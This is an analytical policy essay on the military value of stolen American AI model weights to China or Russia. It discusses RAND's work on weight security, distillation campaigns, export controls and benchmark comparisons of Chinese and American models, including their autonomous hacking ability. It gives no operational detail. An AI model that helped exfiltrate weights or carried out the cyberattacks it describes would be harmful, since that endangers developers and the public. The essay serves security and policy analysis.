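# How much a stolen American AI model would add to Chinese or Russian military power

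## What a stolen model is, and what a net assessment compares

The military value of a stolen AI model is how much more an armed force could do with a copy of it than it can already do with other models. These are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks from written instructions. American companies run their best models on their own servers and do not let customers copy them. Chinese companies build rival models and publish many of them for anyone to download, so both China and Russia have models they can use without stealing an American one.

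Most writing on the subject concerns China. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), aim to wage "intelligentized warfare," in which AI helps find targets, advise commanders and steer unmanned weapons. In Chinese doctrine, this stage follows the mechanized force and the "informatized" force, which relies on networks.

### What the weights are

A language model is a long series of calculations. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers to produce a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they start as random values. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare each prediction with the token that followed, and adjust the weights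 slightly to reduce the error. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the developer saves them to disk.

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect model weights, which it chose because they bring together expensive computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cited an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most of this work). It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights without copying them has to assemble the computing power, data and methods again.

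The trained weights are small by comparison. RAND put the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, in the terabytes. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a trillion weights fill two terabytes, which an ordinary external hard drive can hold. A copy performs as well as the original because it does the same arithmetic. Stolen weights are a finished product, unlike most things that spies have taken from defence companies. A thief who steals drawings of a jet engine still has to learn to make the engine, and may fail at the metallurgy for years.

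Running a model also costs little compared with training it. RAND estimated that models of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. Money is not the only constraint, though, because American export controls limit which chips China can buy.

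What does the thief still lack? RAND named two prerequisites for using stolen weights without restriction or monitoring. One is inference compute, the chips and power needed to run the model. The other is the architecture, the layout of layers into which the numbers fit, and RAND thought that an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves. That is a short list, and it fits RAND's concern, which was misuse of any kind by anyone. An armed force that wants to plan operations with the model needs a good deal more:

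- The training data and the code that ran the training are not in the file. The holder can adjust the model but cannot easily produce its successor, and the original developer goes on improving its own version.
- A commercial AI product includes much software besides the model, such as the programs that let it search documents, operate other software and keep track of a long task. The thief has to write that software or take it separately.
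- One user needs few chips. Thousands of analysts working at once, or thousands of automated agents, need a data centre.
- The model has never seen the PLA's own maps, sensor records or procedures, and somebody has to prepare them in a form that it can use.
- Engineers who did not build the model have to find out for themselves where it fails.

How much these gaps matter depends on the thief. China has large AI companies whose staff do this kind of work on their own models every day.

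### Four ways to obtain American capability

Theft is one of four ways a foreign military can get some of an American model's ability, and the other three are cheaper or less risky. The four ways differ in what the military ends up holding and whether the American company can take it back.

A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the weights secret, and open-weight if anyone may download them. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model has the whole model. They can run it on computers with no internet connection, retrain it on secret data and remove any limits the developer trained into it. The developer cannot recall the copy.

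Downloading an open-weight model gives the same control as stealing one, with no crime and no risk of exposure. RAND left such models out of its study because there is no point in guarding one copy of a public file. The best American models are usually closed, but a frontier model can be open-weight. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Llama 4, whose weights Meta had published, as a frontier system alongside Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7.

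Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies that have reported such campaigns against them, in breach of their terms of service. The institute, an advocacy group, treats distillation as the most prominent form of Chinese AI theft. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation transfers only part of the stronger model's ability. The student model learns from the answers it was given, and its developer needs a capable model to start from and has to do a training run.

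The last route is to pay for access, which means sending requests to the American company's servers over the internet and getting answers back. Customers can use the full ability of a released model, but the company can keep records, refuse requests and close the account. An armed force that planned operations this way would be sending its plans to an American company. Paid access therefore suits routine work, such as translating public documents or writing ordinary code. It also supplies the answers that distillation starts from.

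Spies can also steal knowledge about how to build models, such as training methods, chip designs or software, without taking any weights. CSET's testimony dealt with these broader trade secrets. They help a country build better models of its own, but this is slower and less certain than stealing a finished model.

### Net assessment

Net assessment is a Pentagon term for judging military strength by comparison. The Office of Net Assessment dates from 1973, under President Nixon, and its first director, Andrew Marshall, ran it until January 2015. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* quotes Marshall's description of the work as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. The official definition, in the Defense Department's directive on the office, also includes technological, political and economic factors. Divergent Options'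 *Assessing “Reflections on Net Assessment” by Andrew W. Marshall* quotes that definition, which says the purpose is to find problems and opportunities that deserve senior officials' attention.

Marshall wanted this instead of a simple count of forces. *Andrew W. Marshall*, a page on the quotation site QuoteWise, attributes to him the complaint that most attempts to measure military power only tabulate men and weapons. He reportedly called this "an evasion of the problem" because it leaves out how well one country's forces could deal with another's. Two navies with equal numbers of submarines are badly unequal if one fleet is noisy and has to leave port through a strait where the other side has laid microphones.

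An analyst in this tradition starts with a particular contest, which may be a region or a type of warfare. The analyst follows the long-run trends on both sides and reads each side's doctrine to learn what it is trying to do, then looks for asymmetries, the places where one side has an advantage that the other cannot cheaply match. Scenarios and war games are used to test the conclusions. The method is inexact. A declassified memo from the Department of Defense (1974) described the message of an early naval assessment as essentially right but its measures as "still rather crude", so that a moderately sophisticated critic could partly discredit them. The memo also questioned the assumptions behind many of the major naval analyses of the time.

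A net assessment of a stolen model has to compare it with the domestic alternative, meaning the best model the foreign military could use without the theft, whether home-made or downloaded. A list of the American model's capabilities alone would be the kind of table Marshall objected to. The assessment also has to include how fast the alternative is improving, the chips and skilled people available to run either model, and the military tasks in which a better model would change the outcome. It has to include the American side as well. If American companies have already used a model to find and repair flaws in their own software, a foreign service that later steals it will find fewer flaws to exploit.

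On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that specialised in such comparisons. The memo, which Breaking Defense obtained and reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), reassigned all the employees and cancelled the related contracts. The office cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), which also cited a spokesman's suggestion that it would reopen with a new focus. Hegseth restored it in October 2025, at a lower rank and with less money.

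Opinions of the closure depended on what people thought the office had achieved. Krepinevich, who once worked there, credited the office's dozen or so staff in *Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* with foreseeing the return of great-power rivalry and China's military challenge decades ahead. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, expected the Pentagon to turn towards short-term priorities, understand Chinese strategy less well and run a greater risk of miscalculation. The closure came at an awkward time, since Chinese AI models were improving fast.

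### What the public record contains

As of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model. Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, and attributed neither leak to a foreign government.

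Many thefts of things other than AI models have been confirmed or alleged. A former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. The account does not identify a model's weights among those secrets. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House hearing in June 2026 about a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. Shedd called the campaign instrumental in China's economic and military rise. His claim covers several decades and every kind of technology, so it does not show how much one AI model would add.

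The most prominent public discussion of spying against AI companies took place on July 21, 2026, at a House Intelligence Committee hearing that also covered other subjects. The committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) describes the hearing as part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the two opening statements mention AI in lists of new threats, along with drones and biotechnology. The witnesses went further, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that if you are China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security advisor in Donald Trump's first term, said that the years of counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from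 tracking Chinese spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, wanted stricter enforcement of chip controls and better counterintelligence.

Defense One's account of the hearing mentions Chinese thefts of national security information, notably data on military aircraft, and accusations of distillation made by the White House and American AI companies. It reports no announcement of stolen weights. Seth Jones's written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, describes Chinese hacking as a way to skip the long research and development phase for new technologies. The hearing is good evidence that experienced officials regard the AI companies as a target, but it offers almost no evidence about the size of the military gain from a successful theft.

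The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A company may not notice that someone has copied its files, and a government that knows of a theft has reasons to keep it secret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attached a classified annex to its joint report on Chinese AI models in November, so some of what Congress knows is not public.

That report also bears on this subject, although its main concern is American dependence on Chinese open-weight models. It finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and it has an annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. A full comparison would set a stolen American model against the best Chinese or Russian alternative for each task and date, and would allow for chips and organisation. No public document appears to do this, although a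 classified one may exist, so the estimate has to be assembled from reports written for other purposes. RAND's report is typical. Its subject is how to keep the weights safe, so RAND interviewed 32 specialists in information security, AI or insider threats and had no need to ask what the PLA would do with the weights.

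## Gross value and net uplift

The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief would have used instead. Gross value is what the model is worth compared with having no such model, or with training one from scratch. Net uplift is what it adds beyond the domestic alternative on a given task at a given date. The two can differ greatly, and the best-known early estimates were of gross value.

### The two measures

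Both are subtractions:

- Gross value = performance with the stolen model − performance with no AI model
- Net uplift = performance with the stolen model − performance with the best domestic alternative, at the same date

Performance here means whatever score suits the task, such as the share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose naval analysts can identify the ship in an incomplete radar report 20 percent of the time without AI, 50 percent with a domestic model and 60 percent with a stolen American one. The stolen model's gross value is 40 percentage points, but its net uplift is 10, because the navy already gets the other 30 from the AI it has.

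The date matters because domestic developers keep releasing better models, while the stolen copy improves only if its new owner works on it. If the domestic model reaches 58 percent a year later, the net uplift falls to 2 points, though the gross value is still 40. If it reaches 65 percent, the analysts no longer have a use for the stolen model on this task. The task matters too, because a navy might use one domestic model for translation and another for writing code, and an American model that is only slightly better on average could be far better at one job.

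A ten-point gain can also matter more or less than it first appears. Suppose an operation has five steps like this one, all of which must succeed, and their outcomes are independent. The chance of success is about 3 percent with the domestic model and about 8 percent with the stolen one. The stolen model more than doubles the navy's chance of success, but the operation still fails more than nine times in ten. Reporting only the ratio would hide that high failure rate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

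One experiment could measure both gross value and net uplift. Researchers would give the same task to three groups, one with ordinary tools, one with the domestic model and one with the American model. Existing human-uplift studies, which test what people can do with AI's help, typically compare a model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That comparison measures gross value. The paper suggests comparing a new model with other available models to measure what its release would add.

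AI safety researchers make a similar distinction between absolute risk, which is the total danger, and marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including unaided human performance, the models available in an earlier year and a company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that AI developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which one they used. Gross value uses a pre-AI baseline, while net uplift uses a post-AI baseline limited to the models that a particular country's armed forces can get.

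A capability threshold is the level of ability above which a model makes a new military task possible. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, AI companies use the term for the level at which they must add safeguards, and the two levels often coincide. In the radar example, suppose commanders will act on an identification only if the analysts are right at least 55 percent of the time. Analysts reach that level only with the stolen model, so its 10-point gain over the domestic model decides whether the navy uses the system.

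### Early estimates were gross

RAND's 2024 report described a thief as gaining access to "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work", and it judged the value of weights by what it takes to produce them. This suited a report about every sort of attacker, including those with no AI industry behind them, because gross value and net uplift are nearly the same for those attackers. The two differ for China, which has its own AI industry.

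The report's lead author, Sella Nevo, went further a few months later in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo said that a thief avoids "at least hundreds of millions of dollars" in training costs, and that the true saving was probably much larger because the published figures leave out talent and infrastructure.

The hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train the model are what the thief saves if the alternative is to train an equal one from scratch. But a Chinese military laboratory that cannot steal the American model would normally use a Chinese one that somebody else has already paid for. In the radar example, the laboratory would then give up 10 points of performance and save the cost of the theft. The training cost counts toward the military value of the theft only if China would otherwise have spent that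 money on closing the gap. Even then, the saving is in money and chips, which China might or might not put to military use.

Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make stolen weights less valuable. Nevo thought this depended on the thief's purpose, and granted the point about competition between countries, but said theft might still give the thief "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise."

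That last phrase makes it a net claim, since it compares the thief's position with and without the theft. But the claim lacks a baseline, because Nevo names no country or rival model. "Years" could be right for a state with no AI companies and wrong for one with several good ones. The figure was also a spoken judgment in an interview about security, not a measurement of what China would gain.

### Marginal risk in American policy

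American officials were meanwhile working out a net comparison for a different question, whether to restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to advise the president on this after an executive order of October 2023. It asked for public comments and received 332.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

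- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when the developer keeps them secret.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, including internet search engines and smaller AI models.
- The risk comes from future models and goes beyond what people can already do with weights that are public.

The last condition is close to net uplift. If a new model can do no more than those already in circulation, keeping it secret protects very little. Likewise, a thief who already has an equal model gains very little by stealing the new one.

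NTIA's assessments of particular dangers show how much a model's net uplift can shrink when alternatives are already available. In July 2024, it found that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift over information on the internet for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called the marginal risk for hacking unclear, partly because attackers could already get capable tools for free. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so neither finding is much of a guide to the effect of a theft now. NTIA advised the government to track the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open ones, a lag it put at "months or years". It concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be.

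Six months later, another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, went beyond advice. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule, required companies to get a licence before sending certain model weights abroad. The rule aimed to prevent theft indirectly, by keeping the best American weights out of places where someone could steal them or pass them on. Officials therefore had to decide which models were worth stealing.

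The bureau started with the amount of computing used in training, which it considered a reasonable proxy for ability. The rule covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or a hundred trillion trillion calculations. The government would normally refuse a licence for most countries, but companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could use an exception if they met security conditions. The bureau said it was this strict because a single leak could do extreme damage and anyone with the weights could copy them around the world.

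The bureau did not control models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It reasoned that controls would achieve nothing, because copies of these models were already stored all over the world and similar ones were "available from foreign sources". It noted that these weaker models had already shown some worrying capabilities, but government experts agreed that models trained at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. In effect, officials used one number both as a capability threshold and as an estimate of what foreigners already had.

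A second exemption made the comparison more explicit. The rule did not cover a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, because someone who could download the better model would have "no incentive to divert" the worse one. The threshold would therefore rise with each stronger published model, as *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains. For example, if a company published an open-weight model as good as closed models trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence. The publisher could be American or Chinese, so a strong enough release from a Chinese company could have loosened an American export control.

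This was still not a full estimate of net uplift for the PLA. The rule's baseline was the best model anyone could download, but the PLA can also use Chinese models with closed weights. The rule also ranked models by their combined score on widely used benchmarks. A closed American model could score below the best open one, and so be exempt from control, while being much better at a task that mattered to a military.

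The only part of the rule for which the bureau gave a figure in months concerned chips rather than weights. In countries that were neither close partners nor barred, approved data-centre companies could buy chips up to a ceiling that rose every quarter through 2026. By 2027 it would be eight times as high as at the start of 2025. The bureau set the ceiling to allow clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size needed to train the most advanced models. Officials were evidently willing to let these countries have the training capacity of a year earlier. The 12-month figure is not an estimate of how much a stolen model is worth or how far China trails, because it applied to other countries and limited chip purchases.

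The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the administration promised a formal notice and a replacement but gave no timetable. The administration said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Those objections don't settle whether the bureau was right to compare closed models with what foreigners could already obtain.

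### The case for absolute measures

Some analysts think such comparisons distract from the danger. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, Remler (2026) argues that the United States should judge Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far it trails American AI. Remler writes that a policy based on rankings leads to "complacency" when the American lead grows and "defeatism" when it shrinks.

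If a Chinese system can run a hacking campaign on its own, an American hospital or power company is in danger whether or not an American system could do it better. This is consistent with net uplift, which measures the difference between two models' abilities, not a lead in months. To calculate it, an analyst must first know what each model can do.

Remler adds that some levels of ability matter much more than others, and that talk of an AI race obscures whether Chinese systems have reached them. One of the report's graphs shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening on a set of hacking exercises, while another uses the same scores to show both countries' models climbing towards marked levels of danger. Remler judged in June 2026 that the leading Chinese models tested could help with isolated parts of an attack but still needed human guidance for complex ones, while OpenAI's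 GPT-5 could do some of the work of a mid-level operator. Chinese systems might reach that level during 2026.

This example makes theft look more valuable. By Remler's account, an American model had for a time passed an important threshold that the Chinese models had not. A Chinese intelligence service with a copy of GPT-5 could have crossed it early. Measuring the lead in months would not have shown this, because a six-month lead might include an important threshold or none.

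Nevo is right that a model that can help someone do "something terrible" can still do so after its developer has released a better one. This answers a common reason for dismissing stolen weights, which is that they will soon be out of date. But Nevo is comparing the stolen model with later American models. Net uplift depends on how it compares with the thief's own models. As those improve, the stolen model can add less and less to what the thief could do without it, even if it remains just as dangerous.

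These premises imply a large gain from theft only if the thief could not already do the terrible thing. Nevo had every kind of attacker in mind, and this condition will often hold for a small group with no good model of its own. For the PLA, it has to be checked task by task. Remler's *Red Lines* is about the danger from Chinese AI as a whole, most of which would exist even if nobody ever stole an American model. A government needs to know that total to decide how to defend itself. To work out how much of it guarding the weights could prevent, the government also needs to know how much theft would add.

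### When a domestic model has already crossed the threshold

The obvious reply to Remler and Nevo is that theft adds little once a domestic model can do the dangerous task. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view of published models, arguing that a new one adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are cheap and easy to find elsewhere.

The table illustrates this with the radar example. The numbers are again invented, and we assume that commanders need at least 55 percent accuracy before they will act.

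| Period | Domestic model | Stolen model | Net uplift | Effect of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 40% | 10 points | Neither model is accurate enough to use |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 10 points | Only the stolen model is accurate enough |
| Late | 60% | 70% | 10 points | The navy could already do the task |

The net uplift is the same throughout, but theft gives the navy a new ability only in the middle period. The reply is therefore correct about the late period, although a 10-point gain still means that if the navy handles 1,000 reports a month, the stolen model gets 100 more of them right. That will hardly matter for some tasks, but volume and reliability may be what matters most in others, such as sorting through a very large number of possible targets.

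Passing one threshold also doesn't show that a model can pass the next. *Red Lines* marks three levels on its hacking scores: basic exploitation, multi-step attacks, and complex operations without human help. If a country's own model has reached only the lowest level, a stolen one could still add a lot.

A harder problem is that some thresholds move. In hacking and electronic warfare, the level of ability a model needs depends on the opponent, whereas the chemistry and physics a weapons designer needs stay the same whatever software the other side has. If American companies use their newest models to repair the flaws that a Chinese model can find, a Chinese model that was good enough last year may fall below the threshold without getting any worse. The gap between the two sides partly decides the result in these fields, so Remler's advice to concentrate on absolute ability works less well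 there.

Measuring uplift against the current baseline can also hide earlier losses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because developers keep comparing each new model with the latest ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release against the one before. Theft could have a similar effect. According to Remler, distilling American models already lets Chinese developers close gaps they lack the computing power to close on their own. Suppose the domestic model in the radar example scores 50 percent with such help but would have scored 35 percent without it. One more theft that raises the score to 60 percent adds 10 points to the baseline, but American models have by then contributed 25 points in total.

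The figure of 10 is still the right estimate of what the next theft would add. But it does not measure how much China has gained from American models altogether, and it does not justify leaving a model unguarded. GovAI found that some AI companies' safety policies let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also take account of models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will. NTIA cautioned, alongside its own test, that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Security also has to be in place before anyone knows how good the next model will be. RAND argued in 2024 that companies had to start investing in security at once in case AI improved quickly.

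The reply can be used only if someone establishes that the domestic model has crossed the threshold, and there is little evidence to go on. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. Chinese developers disclose little about their own testing, and Remler found few independent evaluations of their systems. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. Remler wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release.

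## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Recent estimates put Chinese AI models about three to eight months behind American ones. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and count from different dates, so readers need to know the method to interpret any one figure.

Most of the evidence on how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the models of four Chinese developers. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) makes GLM, and Moonshot AI makes Kimi. All four companies have released open-weight models, which outsiders can test on their own computers.

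### How the lead is calculated

Researchers measure the American lead with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers or automatic checks. They combine several benchmarks into an index that gives each model one score. They then count the months between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model first reaching it. The lead is the average of these gaps across several scores.

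Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The shortest gap was four months and the longest was 14.

Its data, which run to December 2025, illustrate the calculation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on March 25, 2025 and scored 144.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed that with 145.3 on July 25, a lag of four months. OpenAI's o3 came out on April 16 and scored 146.8. No Chinese model had matched it by December, so that lag was at least eight months, and the average of the two was at least six. Counting only the scores that Chinese models had already matched would give four months and understate the American lead.

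Epoch AI's scores are estimates, with margins of error running from 141.8 to 146.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 141.9 to 148.4 for the Qwen model. These ranges overlap so much that the Qwen model may not have caught up in July. DeepSeek's updated R1 could also have caught up two months earlier, when it was released in May. Averaging over many models reduces this error, but a lag based on one pair of models can easily be wrong by a couple of months.

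The lag can also be measured backwards from the trailing model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) takes the date each open-weight model's weights became public and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3 the lag was 93 days.

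Kimi was no worse after those 29 days, but a lag measured up to the present grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. The lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from then would make the lag 52 days.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, so the comparison leaves out Chinese models with secret weights and includes American models that anyone can download. The downloadable American models make little difference at present. Amazon's Ergo, the best of them in the comparison, was 177 days behind, so the PLA would gain nothing in general ability by downloading it instead of Kimi.

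The US government has its own method. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) treats the models as students and the benchmark problems as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

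1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI rates models' ability and problems' difficulty on the same scale, which lets it compare models that were not all given the same tests. A model has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of the problems that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

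### What can mislead

Some tests have become too easy to separate the models. When every strong model gets nearly everything right, the test is saturated, and a weaker model appears to have caught up. These are some of CAISI's results from the DeepSeek evaluation:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 92% | 99% |
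| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model trails GPT-5.5 by three points in mathematics but by 34 on PortBench, so the mathematics score alone would make the American lead look almost gone. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, points out that the tests that defined the frontier in 2023 were mostly simple questions suited to the models of the day. As models improve, a fixed set of tests therefore stops distinguishing the best ones.

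Developers can also train a model on the test problems, deliberately or because the problems are all over the internet. CAISI guards against this by including tests that it keeps private, such as PortBench. DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent on a public software test and 44 percent on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same general ability, fell from 73 to 41, so DeepSeek's drop doesn't prove that it trained on the public test. PortBench is probably just harder, or else both companies' models had seen the public problems.

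Results that companies publish about their own models are more flattering. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the newsletter writer scaling01 wrote in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the model's benchmark results, taken at face value, seemed to show that it had caught up with the American frontier, but that the benchmarks themselves needed a closer look. Raschka's index put Kimi K3 at 95 days behind.

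American companies do the same. SPAR, an AI safety research programme, compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found that the companies' own figures were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. Comparing self-reported scores from both countries may therefore give a roughly accurate result, but comparing a Chinese company's own scores with independent tests of American models will not. Independent results also depend on small choices in how a test is run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model's mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

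All these estimates compare models that the public can use or at least knows about. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a thief inside an American company could copy one of those. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it tested the American models' ability with their outer safety filters switched off. A thief would also run a stolen copy without those filters, so in this respect the tests are closer to a thief's position than to a customer's.

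### Why the lead differs by task

A Chinese model can trail American ones by different amounts in different subjects. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, by 84 percent to 67 on one mathematics test and by 84 to 79 on graduate-level science, but it lost on both hacking tests and on software repair. Kimi was therefore less than five and a half months behind on the mathematics and science tests, and more than that on hacking and software repair.

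The difference was greatest on tasks with many steps, where small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and one that does so 95 percent of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps. If a task has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first model will finish about half its attempts and the second about a fifth.

Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects called Kimi K3 the closest open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world on general ability. It did much worse at hacking, the militarily useful skill that researchers have measured most carefully. In the same month, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested it on cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models,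 according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

In one of the exercises, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, TechInformed reported. The later steps required more specialist knowledge and longer sequences of actions, so the step count understates the American lead. The agencies still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, badly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it access. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is less certain than their estimates for other models because CAISI had to base it on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

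Zhipu has done better at hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. That puts it about six months behind overall but only four in hacking, whereas Chinese models usually trail further in hacking than overall. Even so, it scored 21 percent on a test of building working attacks from known flaws, against 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users.

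Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu reported that it beat two leading American models on CyberGym, a test that includes finding flaws in real software, but did less well on other security and coding tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) likened it to Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* because both could build complete attacks on their own. The comparison covers only that ability, not hacking ability as a whole. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

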